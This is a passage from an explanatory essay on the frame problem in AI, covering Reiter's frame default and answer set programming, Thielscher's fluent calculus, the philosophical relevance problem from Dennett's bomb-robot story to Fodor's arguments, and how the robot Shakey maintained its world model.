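The $\mathsf{M}$ means "it is consistent to assume". If a fluent held before the action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, the program may conclude that it does. This resembles the `normally` operator of McCarthy and Hayes, but Reiter worked out what "consistent" has to mean. The conclusions must be consistent with everything the program can derive, including what it derives from other defaults, so the definition risks being circular. Reiter therefore started from a candidate set of conclusions and used it to determine which defaults apply. If those defaults, together with the axioms, yield exactly the candidate set, the set is acceptable. A theory may have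 several acceptable sets.

Lifschitz (2015) reports in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that neither Reiter nor anyone else had tried the frame default on a particular domain. After the Yale shooting scenario, most people in the field doubted that defaults of any kind could solve the frame problem. But nobody had refuted Reiter's frame default. When Hanks and McDermott restated the scenario in default logic, they used a default about abnormality instead.

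Its rescue began in 1987 with an observation about Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Prolog has an operator that succeeds when an attempt to prove something fails. Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that rules containing this operator behave much like Reiter's defaults, so programmers had been running a partial implementation of default logic for years without knowing it. Out of this grew answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a program called a solver computes the acceptable sets of conclusions, now called answer sets. In this notation the end of the shooting story looks like this:

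```
alive(2).
loaded(1).
loaded(2)  :-  loaded(1), not -loaded(2).
-alive(3)  :-  loaded(2).
alive(3)   :-  alive(2), not -alive(3).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The minus sign means that something is false, while `not` means that the program can't derive it. The third and fifth lines are frame defaults. For example, the gun is loaded at time 2 if it was loaded at time 1 and the program can't derive that it isn't. No rule lets the program derive that the gun is unloaded, so it stays loaded. The fourth line then makes the person not alive at time 3, which blocks the last rule. The program has only one answer set, the intended one.

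This works partly because the fourth line is a rule, which can be used only from right to left, and not an ordinary "if ... then" formula. With an ordinary formula, the program could also reason backwards from the person being alive at time 3 to the gun not being loaded at time 2. The scenario in which the gun unloads itself would then return, even with the frame default. The result therefore vindicates the default only in combination with a directional way of writing effects.

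By 2001 engineers had used the method in the RCS Advisor, an answer set program for the reaction control system, which maneuvered the Space Shuttle in orbit. The program checked whether the crew could still maneuver when several parts had failed. One of its rules was a frame default by which a wire keeps its value unless the program can derive that the value has changed. Lifschitz explains that the programmers didn't use explanation closure because closure axioms don't easily accommodate indirect effects. Flipping a switch on the Shuttle directly changes only the switch, and all the other changes follow from rules about the plumbing and wiring.

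### Stating what persists and computing it

A compact theory can still require a lot of computation to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, the effort of writing down what actions leave unchanged, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of computing it. Successor state axioms solve only the representational problem. Like Green's planner, a program that uses them has to carry each unchanged fact through the plan one action at a time, so carrying 20 facts through ten actions takes 200 applications of the axioms.

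Thielscher's remedy is to treat the whole state as a single term, with the fluents joined by the symbol $\circ$, and to describe an action by an equation between the state before and the state after. Let S1 be the situation after the robot moves box 2 from the clock room to the study:

```
State(S0) = at(Box2, ClockRoom) ∘ color(Box2, Red) ∘ z

State(S1) ∘ at(Box2, ClockRoom) = State(S0) ∘ at(Box2, Study)
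```

The variable `z` stands for everything else that is true in S0, whether or not the program knows what it is. The second line is an instance of a state update axiom, which applies if the box is in the clock room and not already in the study. Substituting the first line into the second and canceling the old location gives

```
State(S1) = at(Box2, Study) ∘ color(Box2, Red) ∘ z
```

One step carries over the color and all of `z`, so ten actions take ten steps no matter how many facts they leave unchanged. The equation does what the delete and add lists of STRIPS do, but within classical logic, where the program can also reason backwards from what it observes. In Thielscher's murder example, a nephew pours milk into his aunt's unpoisoned tea, and she drinks the tea and dies of poisoning. From this, the axioms prove that the poison was in the milk.

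This speed can require many axioms. If an action has $n$ effects that each depend on some condition, it may need a separate update axiom for every combination of effects, up to $2^n$ in all. This is manageable when actions have few effects. But an exploding bomb destroys whatever is nearby, so it has no fixed list of effects. Thielscher can still write an axiom for it, but that axiom only describes the update indirectly, and the speed advantage is lost for that step.

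A robot that runs all day builds up a long history of actions. It can answer a question about the present by reasoning back through that history, which takes more computation as the history grows, or it can update its store of facts after each action and discard the history. Logicians call the second method progression. In 1997 Fangzhen Lin and Reiter proved that progression can't always be done in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of objects and their properties. The updated store may need second-order logic, which also quantifies over properties and is much harder to compute with.

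Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, study three classes of action for which first-order logic is enough. The simplest consists of actions that affect only the objects they name, as moving box 2 does. If $n$ is the size of the store, $m$ the size of the successor state axioms, and $c$ the number of individual facts the action could change, the size of the revised store is at most of the order of

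$$2^c (n + m)$$

Since $c$ doesn't grow with the store, this is linear in $n$. The other two classes allow wider effects, but growth is still polynomial under reasonable assumptions. Earlier work had shown that such updates were possible, but the size of the updated store matters too, because every later query has to search it. The bound is for a single action, though, so over a sequence of actions, a bound of this form still allows the store to grow by a constant factor each time.

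### What the solutions assume

The problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed can fairly be called "more-or-less solved." Researchers now treat the solution as standard. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), for instance, includes successor state axioms in its theory. The qualification "more-or-less" is needed because the solution assumes that every change comes from an action the theory names, that actions happen one at a time, in discrete steps and with definite outcomes, and that the designer has listed all their effects. Most of these assumptions appear in a list of limitations given by Brachman and Levesque.

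The most important assumption is that the list is complete, because the biconditional in a successor state axiom implies that any change the designer forgot to list did not happen. Schubert thought this assumption unrealistic even for simple robots. It is hard to write axioms that cover every change in which objects are next to each other, as the designers of STRIPS found when they resorted to deleting all the robot's `nextTo` statements at once. He therefore preferred to write explanation closure axioms by hand, and only for changes whose causes the designer knew.

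Designers can shorten the list by leaving the indirect effects to general laws, but the laws then need a direction from cause to effect, as with the light and its switches. In McIlraith's example of a power plant, water enters a pipe if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply are working. McIlraith reads this law as running only from pump and power to water, so turning on the pump makes water flow and doesn't make the power supply fail. McIlraith also gives a procedure that compiles such laws into successor state axioms. The procedure works when the laws contain no loops, which is why the paper's title includes "(Sometimes)".

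A more recent approach leaves the laws as they are. Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, work with large stores of facts accompanied by general definitions. An action deletes and inserts only explicitly stored facts, and a reasoning program then derives the rest again from the updated store. They prove that the action's indirect effects are exactly what follows from that store. If the robot moves a cup from the cupboard to the sink, the spoon in it moves too without further instructions, provided that nobody has stored the spoon's location separately. If somebody has, and the definitions forbid being in two places, the program reports a contradiction but does not resolve it.

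The definitions use a very expressive language, and even for plans of limited length, the worst-case planning time grows at least doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Some reasoning programs have a faster mode that reuses earlier work after a small change. Sharafi and Shahbazi ran small tests of such modes in only a few programs and got some wrong answers after removing facts from the store, which is the operation that should get rid of stale conclusions.

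Concurrent actions cause more problems for frame axioms than for explanation closure. The frame axiom that a robot still holds the box after walking is false if the robot can drop things while it walks, but the closure axiom that a box no longer held has been put down or dropped remains true. Schubert extended explanation closure to simultaneous actions by several agents. For example, if a man and a robot are the only agents in a room, and all they have done is walk about and carry a box, it follows that nobody has painted the cat. But he couldn't provide a general way to determine who the relevant agents are when the room is part of a larger world.

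Uncertain outcomes are less trouble. In Thielscher's system, the axiom for tossing a coin simply gives two possible resulting states joined by "or".

The stock of actions can also change while a program is running, as it does in agent harnesses, the software that connects an AI agent to its tools. Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, describes an agent that has to multiply 23 by 17 but has no calculator. Loading a calculator module is an ordinary action, except that it adds a new action and the laws that go with it. Ji's theory covers such changes without making the standard reasoning tasks harder in the worst case. It also separates facts that persist by inertia, such as that a tool is registered, from facts that the program must justify anew in every state, such as that the tool is ready for use, and that stop holding when their justification does. The designer still has to describe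 each module in advance, and the theory allows only one action at a time.

To handle sensing, the theory must represent what the robot knows as well as what is true. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque did this by adding a fluent that relates the actual situation to those that are possible as far as the robot knows. Looking into the clock room doesn't move any boxes, but it eliminates the possibilities that conflict with what the robot sees. The fluent has its own successor state axiom, so knowledge persists by the same mechanism as the location of a box. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) adapts this approach to obligations, with legal contracts in mind. In its example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it again, and the duty lasts until something explicitly ends it.

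Unseen events are the hardest to accommodate, because allowing for them weakens the law of inertia. If the theory includes a cleaner who may move boxes at night, the program can no longer prove in the morning that box 2 is in the clock room, because in some possible histories the cleaner has moved it to the basement. If the theory leaves the cleaner out, the program will sometimes prove that the box is in the clock room when it has been moved. In both cases, the robot has to check where the box is.

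## How can a machine tell which of its beliefs to reconsider?

Checking where box 2 is takes one trip to the clock room. But the robot may have thousands of other stored statements, and any of them may have become false since it last looked. It can't check them all, so it needs a way to pick out the few that matter. This is the relevance problem. Philosophers began discussing it in the late 1970s and called it the frame problem too, which has caused confusion ever since.

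*The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) separates an external view of the frame problem, in which a designer has to find a good notation and good rules, from an internal view, in which the running system has to revise its own beliefs correctly and efficiently. The logical frame problem is the designer's problem, and successor state axioms largely solve it. A robot with these axioms can work out whether a given stored statement is still true after an action, but the axioms don't help it choose which statements to check.

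### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration is a story in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans and carries out an action called `PULLOUT(Wagon, Room)`, which pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored this fact but didn't infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. Dennett traces the failure to the STRIPS assumption, since nobody had listed the bomb among the things the action would move.

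The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the color of the walls. The bomb goes off just as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. Its deductions are all valid, and given enough time it would have reached the one about the bomb.

So the designers teach a third robot, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers yell at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and then the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to derive an implication before it can label it, so it does all of R1D1's work and the labeling too.

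Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why adding axioms doesn't help. An axiom can only permit further conclusions. If the designers add axioms about relevance, the program can still derive all the useless theorems, along with new ones about their irrelevance. Dennett concludes that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without first examining it.

Better knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1 either. Dennett imagines giving it the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others before time runs out. Since R1D1 already has the right beliefs about the future, Dennett denies that the frame problem is the old problem of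 induction, which concerns what to believe about the future given the evidence.

People routinely seem to know which of their beliefs to reconsider. Dennett's example is making a midnight snack of turkey, bread, mayonnaise and beer. Nobody consciously considers that the beer leaves the bottle when it enters the glass, or that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but anyone would be surprised to find that the mayonnaise was concrete or that someone had glued the glass to the shelf. To be surprised in the same way, a robot would need the right expectations without having gone through a list of everything that might go wrong.

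In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy objected to Dennett's image of a "walking encyclopedia" that walks over a cliff despite all it knows about cliffs. He pointed out that an encyclopedia contains only knowledge, and that without some mechanism to use the knowledge it wouldn't even walk. He wanted a program that would reason from what it knew to a conclusion about what to do, and then do it. But he admitted that no such program existed and that building one involved "poorly understood difficulties".

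### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Most symbolic programs avoid R1D1's fate by changing only the entries for things an action affected, as STRIPS does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy, the name Drew McDermott gave it in 1987. A robot that takes the teacup out of the cupboard doesn't consider whether there is a spoon in the cup, because its task has nothing to do with spoons.

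The strategy takes little computation because the work depends on the number of changes, not on the size of the store. If the list of changes leaves something out, the program keeps a stale fact, such as the spoon's old location, and cannot distinguish it from facts that are still true. This error is only a nuisance with a spoon, but R1, which uses the same strategy, is destroyed because its list of changes omits the bomb.

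Designers can reduce the risk with general laws, such as the rule that things in a container move with it. Dennett doubted that such patches would ever be enough. He noted that if a robot carried a plate of turkey to the table, the turkey would still be in the kitchen in its model unless somebody had redefined "bring" or "plate", and he expected each such repair to cause trouble elsewhere. In his comments on Dennett, McCarthy described a related weakness in programs like STRIPS, which work because somebody has debugged the set of facts they use. If someone adds another true fact, a program that used to draw only true conclusions may start drawing false ones.

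McDermott also thought that carrying facts forward in logic took a lot of computation. McCarthy meant to reply, and in a draft abstract, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), he left himself a note that solving the Tower of Hanoi doesn't change the colors of the disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and ten disks take 1,023 moves. Presumably he meant that a program could prove once that no move changes a color, instead of proving it separately for each move. He ended the note by asking for the most ambitious theorem of this kind that anyone could prove.

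Even with a very fast method of this sort, a robot would still need some assurance that it had found everything that changed before it could safely assume that everything else was unchanged. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

### Fodor's argument

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, call Fodor the founding father of the theory they defend, which holds that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the brain. But Fodor came to believe that the theory works only for part of the mind.

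Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, describes the systems for vision and for recognizing speech as modules. A module is "encapsulated", meaning that it can use only its own limited store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them, because the visual system has no access to what you learned with the ruler. This lack of access prevents the visual system from correcting its mistake, but it also makes the system fast.

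Deciding what to believe is different. Fodor compared it to science, in which a fact from any field may bear on a hypothesis in any other. As he put it, "our botany constrains our astronomy". He also held that the support for one belief depends on the whole set of beliefs. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Revising a belief may draw on anything the reasoner knows.
2. So nobody can set a limit in advance on what the reasoner may have to consult.
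3. A computation over stored sentences needs such a limit to finish in a reasonable time.
4. People revise their beliefs in a reasonable time.
5. So this part of human thought is not a computation over stored sentences.

The claim that revising a belief may draw on anything can mean that any belief might turn out to matter, which is hard to deny. It can also mean, more strongly, that people actually take account of all the relevant evidence they have. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) think that Fodor relies on the stronger reading and that it is false. In their example, you choose osso buco, a veal dish, for Granny's dinner because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specializes in it. You don't recall that she once said you couldn't find good veal any more. People use some of the relevant evidence they have, never all of it, and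 a computer could do the same.

Deise (2008) similarly argues that Fodor holds the mind to a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, objects that Fodor credits individual common sense with what took the scientific community millennia to achieve. The history of science supports Pinker. Dietrich and Fields note that when biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity in the early twentieth century, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory rather than a missing part of it. If a whole profession could be so slow to see what was relevant, there is less reason to think each person has a mysterious ability to see it at once.

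Some evidence also suggests that central processes can be encapsulated, at least in rats. In a commentary published with Fodor's article, the psychologists Gallistel and Cheng described experiments in a rectangular box with one long black wall, one long white wall and a distinctive panel in each corner. The experimenters let a rat see where the food was, removed the rat, and 75 seconds later put it in an identical box with the food buried. No rat dug in the right place significantly more often than in the diagonally opposite place, which has the same position relative to the shape of the box. The wall colors distinguished the two places, but the rats seemed to use only the shape. The restriction was not absolute, because rats could learn to use the panels when the food stayed in one corner over many trials. Gallistel and Cheng knew of no compelling evidence for a similar restriction in people.

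Dietrich and Fields accept that nobody can set a limit in advance, but they draw a different conclusion, that no reasoner can avoid the risk of missing something relevant. Any evidence it leaves out may be relevant, so to avoid the risk it would have to consider every fact in the universe before settling a single belief. No computer or brain could do this. Dietrich and Fields also argue from quantum mechanics that no physical system could, but this argument seems unnecessary because the shortage of time already supports the conclusion.

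They propose a "promiscuous" search. The system compares a new belief with the obviously relevant ones, and also with others chosen almost indiscriminately, guided only by slight similarities. It will miss some connections but sometimes find one that no rule of relevance would have predicted. They offer this as a sketch, without a working program.

### Looking things up

Search engines seem to be a counterexample to the premise that a computation needs a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that you can type "banana" and "mandolin" into a search engine and get every page that mentions both, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. The engine does this without excluding any of its data. It uses an index, prepared beforehand, that lists the pages containing each word, and it reads only the lists for the words you typed. So a program can have fast access to everything it has stored.

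An index would even have saved R1. Before pulling the wagon, the robot could have looked up every statement containing the name `Wagon` and found `on(Bomb, Wagon)`.

The Encyclopedia answers that the person chose the words. This leaves unexplained how a reasoner could work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins. Suppose our robot is about to push box 2 across the study at nine in the morning, and the neighbor downstairs works nights. The relevant facts are that pushing a heavy box makes noise, that the noise carries through the floor, and that the neighbor is asleep. The statement about the neighbor does not mention the box, so looking up `Box2` won't find it.

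The program could follow links from one statement to the next, such as from the box to the floor and from the floor to the apartment below. But if each statement leads to 20 others, four steps can lead to 160,000. These would include the relevant fact that the neighbor is asleep, but also irrelevant ones such as the floor's date of manufacture. An index makes each link faster to follow but doesn't reduce the number of links. The objection therefore refutes the claim that fast access requires isolated data, but leaves open how the program can tell where to look.

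Fodor later gave a different argument, which Ludwig and Schneider distinguish from the relevance problem. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. A computation responds only to the form of a sentence, and "there will be no wind tomorrow" has the same form in both plans. Fodor concluded that computation can't account for the difference. If he were right, neither faster computation nor better indexing would help.

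Ludwig and Schneider answer with an example that Fodor discussed. The sentence "John loves Mary" adds three words to any text, but whether the total is then odd or even depends on how many words the text already had. Similarly, a sentence about the wind can keep the same form but affect two plans differently, because it combines with different sentences in each. They conclude that Fodor has no in-principle objection, and that the relevance problem remains an "empirical puzzle". Past failures to solve it may be some evidence that it is hard, but they don't show that further work is pointless.

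### Contexts and stopping rules

The obvious engineering answer is for a designer to list what is relevant to each task. When the robot takes a cup from the cupboard, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or reach the shelf underneath if it is cleaning the cupboard.

But the robot has to recognize which context it is in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, argued that this leads to a regress. To recognize the context, the robot must pick out the relevant features of its surroundings. Which features are relevant depends on a broader context, which it must also recognize, and so on. For instance, a boiling kettle suggests that someone is making tea, but they might be cleaning the kettle. To tell the difference, the robot has to know what else to look at.

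A designer can stop the regress by fixing the contexts in advance. This works in chess, where the program never has to determine which game it is playing. Minsky and the psychologist Roger Schank tried to extend it to daily life with stored stereotypes, which Minsky called frames (a different use of the word) and Schank called scripts. A restaurant script would list what normally happens there, so the program could attend to certain features and assume the rest. Dennett thought such programs did well as long as events roughly followed the script. When events didn't, the programs reminded him of insects that carry on with a fixed routine after it has stopped making sense. People use stereotypes too, but they can usually reconsider when one fails.

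Dreyfus thought the frame problem comes partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behavior at all, a view Wheeler (2008) sets out in *Cognition in Context*. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, considers this too hasty. Dreyfus also granted that the early robots built without stored world models had only "finessed" the problem.

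A less drastic reply is that a reasoner can stop before it has found every consequence. McDermott pointed out that people often miss consequences they had all the information to foresee, as beginners at chess do. Theories of bounded rationality, which go back to the economist Herbert Simon, judge a reasoner by how well it uses limited time and computing power. By this standard, R1D1's mistake was trying to find every consequence.

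Fodor replied that this allows a limit but doesn't specify where to set it. If R1D1's designers make it act after ten seconds of deduction, its survival depends on whether it considers the bomb before the color of the walls. A limit on effort is useful only if the reasoner tends to consider the important things first.

Sperber and Wilson offer an account of how people might do this. In their theory, a piece of information is more relevant the more it changes your beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Suppose you have bought a lottery ticket and somebody tells you one of two things:

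- You have won $500.
- Exactly one of these two claims is true: that you haven't won $500, and that 49 isn't the square root of 2207.

The square root of 2207 is about 47, so both messages tell you that you have won $500. But the second takes more work to understand, so it is less relevant.

The mind can't calculate this ratio for every belief it might consult, because the calculation would use up the effort it was meant to save. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it starts with whatever is easiest to notice or recall, continues a line of thought while the results are improving, and drops it when they decline. Hamlet's problem then has a simple answer in principle. Several lines of thought are always competing for attention, and the mind stops pursuing one when another seems likely to yield more.

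Starting with what comes easily to mind works only if it tends to matter. Sperber and Wilson think that it does, because of evolution and learning. People notice sudden noises and moving objects, and seeing a snake brings to mind beliefs about snakes. Sperber and Wilson accept that people using this method will abandon some valuable lines of thought too early, and say that this is why an individual has so little chance of making a scientific discovery.

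This is a reasonable answer to Fodor's claim that no principled limit exists. It is less useful to someone building a robot, because a robot has no evolutionary history. Its designer or its training has to supply the tendency to consider bombs before walls.

### A crowd of specialists

In Fodor's picture, one central process must search the whole store of beliefs. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, and Bernard Baars, a psychologist, proposed dividing the work. The Conscious Entities blog post *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses their proposal, with Dennett's robots as background. Their proposal rests on Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialist processes running at the same time. These processes compete to put a message into a shared workspace, and the winning message goes out to all of them. Each process has to respond only if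 the message bears on its own area.

In Dennett's story, the plan to pull out the wagon would go to every specialist at once. The one that tracks the bomb would respond, and the one that deals with wall colors would not. No process has to search the whole store, but any part of the store can affect the decision. If a thousand specialists each took a hundredth of a second, they could all finish in that time if they really ran in parallel, while one process doing all their work in turn would take ten seconds.

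The proposal weakens Fodor's inference that open-ended relevance leads to endless search. But it needs specialists that can recognize what is relevant to their own areas, and a competition that the right message usually wins. If 50 specialists respond to the plan, the rules of the competition have to favor the one reporting the bomb, so those rules must solve part of the relevance problem.

In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers also tries to explain how specialized modules could produce flexible thought. He suggests that sentences of ordinary language combine the outputs of different modules. A creative "supposer" generates new sentences, and the mind evaluates them with principles it already uses to interpret conversation and judge what other people say. Carruthers expects that computers could run such a system in a reasonable time.

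### Fridgeons

Fodor also objected to the law of inertia itself. The law is a good default because most things stay the same when something happens, but whether they do depends on what you count as a thing that can change. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when he switches it on and stops being one when he switches it off.

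Logic has no trouble with this. One line is enough:

```
fridgeon(x, s)  <->  particle(x) and on(Fridge, s)
```

A program can store whether the refrigerator is on and derive the rest when it needs to. Fodor argued that "most things don't change" is true only if we leave out predicates like `fridgeon`, and he wanted to know what principle allows us to leave them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.

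Ordinary predicates can cause the same trouble as fridgeons, which no engineer would put in a robot's model. Suppose a designer records the position of each object in a house as `leftOf(x, Robot)` or `rightOf(x, Robot)`. Whenever the robot turns around, almost every entry becomes false. If the designer instead records which room each object is in, turning around changes none of the entries. The sleeping dog strategy works much better with the second vocabulary, even though the house and the robot's movements are the same, so inertia depends partly on which predicates the designer chooses.

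Sperber and Wilson explain why people don't think about fridgeons. Learning that a particle is a fridgeon lets you infer nothing else. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and draw further conclusions from those. People favor concepts that allow such inferences, usually because the concepts belong to a theory about causes. This is more an explanation of human habits than the principle Fodor asked for, and Sperber and Wilson admit that people also have elaborate concepts that aren't true of anything, as in astrology.

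### Whose problem is it?

Some AI researchers thought the philosophers were using the name "frame problem" for a different, wider problem. Patrick Hayes, who with McCarthy had named the frame problem, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." McDermott subtitled his own essay "Why AI is innocent of the frame problem". In his comments on Dennett, McCarthy proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem and giving the wider one a more descriptive name. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem".

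Dennett had already apologized for borrowing the term. He called the wider difficulty "the whole pudding", a phrase he got from Hayes, and argued that if solving the narrow problem only moved the difficulty elsewhere, the name should move with it. Gryz (2013) writes in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that while AI researchers were trying to solve the problem, philosophers changed the question to why it was so hard.

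The complaint about the use of the name "frame problem" is fair. McCarthy and Hayes never offered frame axioms as a theory of relevance, so it is unfair to fault the later solutions in logic for not providing one. But the complaint doesn't answer Fodor's question of how a machine can tell which beliefs to reconsider, and Dennett's robot R1D1 would still be deducing irrelevant facts about the wagon's wheels.

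The scope of each argument depends on what it assumes about memory. Minsky's point about axioms applies only to systems that derive conclusions from stored sentences, and so does Fodor's argument about the wind, because it depends on the form of a sentence. Dreyfus's regress is a problem for any designer who tries to write rules for recognizing contexts, and he hoped that a creature without such rules would escape it. The fridgeon example applies somewhat more widely, because a system that learns its own way of describing the world can also end up with descriptions that change too often to be useful.

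Every reasoner, including a person, has to find the right knowledge in time, which is why Dennett called the frame problem "everyone's problem". Dietrich and Fields's argument that any shortcut may miss something relevant applies to both neural networks and theorem provers. A network may have no entry `on(Bomb, Wagon)` that could become outdated. But if somebody mentions that the bomb is on the wagon and, a thousand words later, asks the network to fetch the battery, it still has to use the earlier fact when it handles the request, and only tests can show how reliably it does so.

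## What did the robot Shakey need to know about its rooms, and could it have done without?

Unlike Dennett's imaginary robots, Shakey had to move through real rooms, using a symbolic world model. *Shakey*, a 2017 retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, some of whom built the robot, calls it the first system to combine AI software with physical hardware. The robot was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range finder on top, wire "cat whiskers" that registered contact, and a bar for pushing boxes, but no arm. A mainframe computer controlled it by radio. According to Fikes (1993), it got its name because the camera shook whenever the robot moved.

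### A building in 170 axioms

The model in the 1971 report by Raphael and colleagues covers seven rooms, eight doors and three boxes. The rooms are a hallway, an office, a room with a clock on the wall, a room with a ramp, two rooms named after the machines in them (a PDP-10 computer and a Unimate industrial arm), and a "mystery room". Here are some of the 170 axioms, with the names spelled out:

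```
at(Robot, 7, 5)
positionError(Robot, 0.1, 0.1)
inRoom(Robot, UnimateRoom)
at(Box2, 26, 27)
inRoom(Box2, ClockRoom)
radius(Box2, 1.5)
pushable(Box2)
joins(PdpClockDoor, PdpRoom, ClockRoom)
unblocked(PdpClockDoor, ClockRoom)
unblocked(PdpClockDoor, PdpRoom)
roomStatus(ClockRoom, Known)
roomStatus(MysteryRoom, Unknown)
```

Distances are in feet. Each doorway has two `unblocked` statements because a box can stand on either side of it. Raphael and colleagues thought the model was large compared with those of earlier problem-solving programs. Roughly 115 of the axioms describe rooms, walls and doors, which don't move. About 20 describe the boxes and another 20 describe the robot, including the focus of its camera.

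The robot measured its movements by counting the steps of its motors, so small errors accumulated. After every move, a program increased the estimated error in the robot's position. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.1 feet, each move adds 0.2, and the tolerance is one foot. After the fifth move the estimate is 1.1 feet, so the robot photographs a landmark, such as a doorjamb or a corner, whose coordinates are in the model. A program works out the robot's position from the picture, corrects the model and resets the error estimate.

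Shakey needed an accurate record of its position even to locate a box by sight. The vision program first used the model to calculate where the floor should meet the walls in the picture, then erased everything above that line so that it wouldn't mistake a baseboard or a doorjamb for a box. This worked only if the robot's recorded position relative to the walls was correct to within about a foot.

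The `roomStatus` axioms determined how Shakey responded to something unexpected. In the mystery room, it photographed the path ahead before moving and gave any new object a new name. The designers assumed that it would never meet a new object in a "known" room. If it bumped into something there, the program took a picture to check the robot's position. If the vision program located a box, it filed the coordinates under the name of the nearest box already in the model.

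This rule sensibly corrects the recorded position of a box that has slipped during a push, but if a cleaner swapped box 2 for a similar box, Shakey would mistake the new box for box 2. The designers assumed that nobody would make such a swap.

### The hidden box

Raphael and colleagues describe a test of how Shakey would cope with an unforeseen obstacle. An experimenter types "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK", which means pushing box 2 in front of the door between the clock room and the PDP room. Shakey starts in the Unimate room. STRIPS produces a plan with variables in place of particular rooms and doors:

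```
go to door d1
go through d1, from room r1 to room r2
go to door d2
go through d2, from room r2 to room r3
block door d3 in room r3 with box b
```

The command fixes `d3`, `r3` and `b`. The other variables can take any values that satisfy the preconditions, and their initial values give a route through the mystery room directly into the clock room.

A program called PLANEX carries out the plan. It has a table that lists, for each step, the statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to work from there. PLANEX finds the latest step whose statements are all true in the model and runs it. It then checks the table again instead of assuming that the step succeeded. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that this lets PLANEX repeat failed steps, skip steps that are no longer needed, and call for a new plan when the old one can't work.

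Shakey enters the mystery room and prepares to cross to the clock room door. The experimenters have put a box in front of that door but have not added it to the program's model. The camera shows that the path is blocked, and a second vision routine measures the box, names it `BOX3` and adds it to the model. The routine also records that `BOX3` is blocking the door and assumes, "perhaps optimistically", that the robot can push it.

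The third step of the plan is now impossible. PLANEX tries other values for the variables and finds that the same five steps will work if the robot goes through the PDP room instead. The robot enters the clock room through the door it has to block, then pushes box 2 in front of that door. PLANEX could adapt the plan because the detour had the same form as the original route. A detour through two extra rooms would have needed a new plan from STRIPS.

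A second command tells Shakey to unblock the mystery room door by moving `BOX3`. The robot is in the clock room, with a box on the far side of one door and another box in front of the door it came in by. The new plan takes it around through the ramp room. To plan this route, the program must use its record of a box that the robot can no longer see.

### What the team ran

This account by Raphael and colleagues described "expected results". Nilsson (1984) states in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of extracts from the project's reports, that the team later carried out and filmed the experiments. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) also describe the filmed run, in which the robot finds a box blocking the door to its target room and gets there through another room. The film, Stanford Research Institute's *Shakey* (1972), shows that the robot could recover from the hidden box, but not how often it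 did.

Other experiments tested planning. Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five problems, with and without the ability to reuse parts of earlier plans. Reuse cut the planning time for pushing three boxes together from 14 minutes to under five. The fifth problem needed an 11-step plan, which STRIPS found only with reuse. In another series of experiments, STRIPS produced a 19-step plan to fetch three boxes from three rooms and push them together.

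The real robot could not have carried out two of these five plans, because they include opening a door, and Fikes and colleagues call the routines for opening and closing doors "fictitious". The planning results are therefore evidence about how the program searches for a plan when its model is correct. The filmed run is better evidence about keeping a model correct, but the only surprise in it was a stationary box in the one room where the designers had told the program to expect surprises.

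### A box in an "unblocked" doorway

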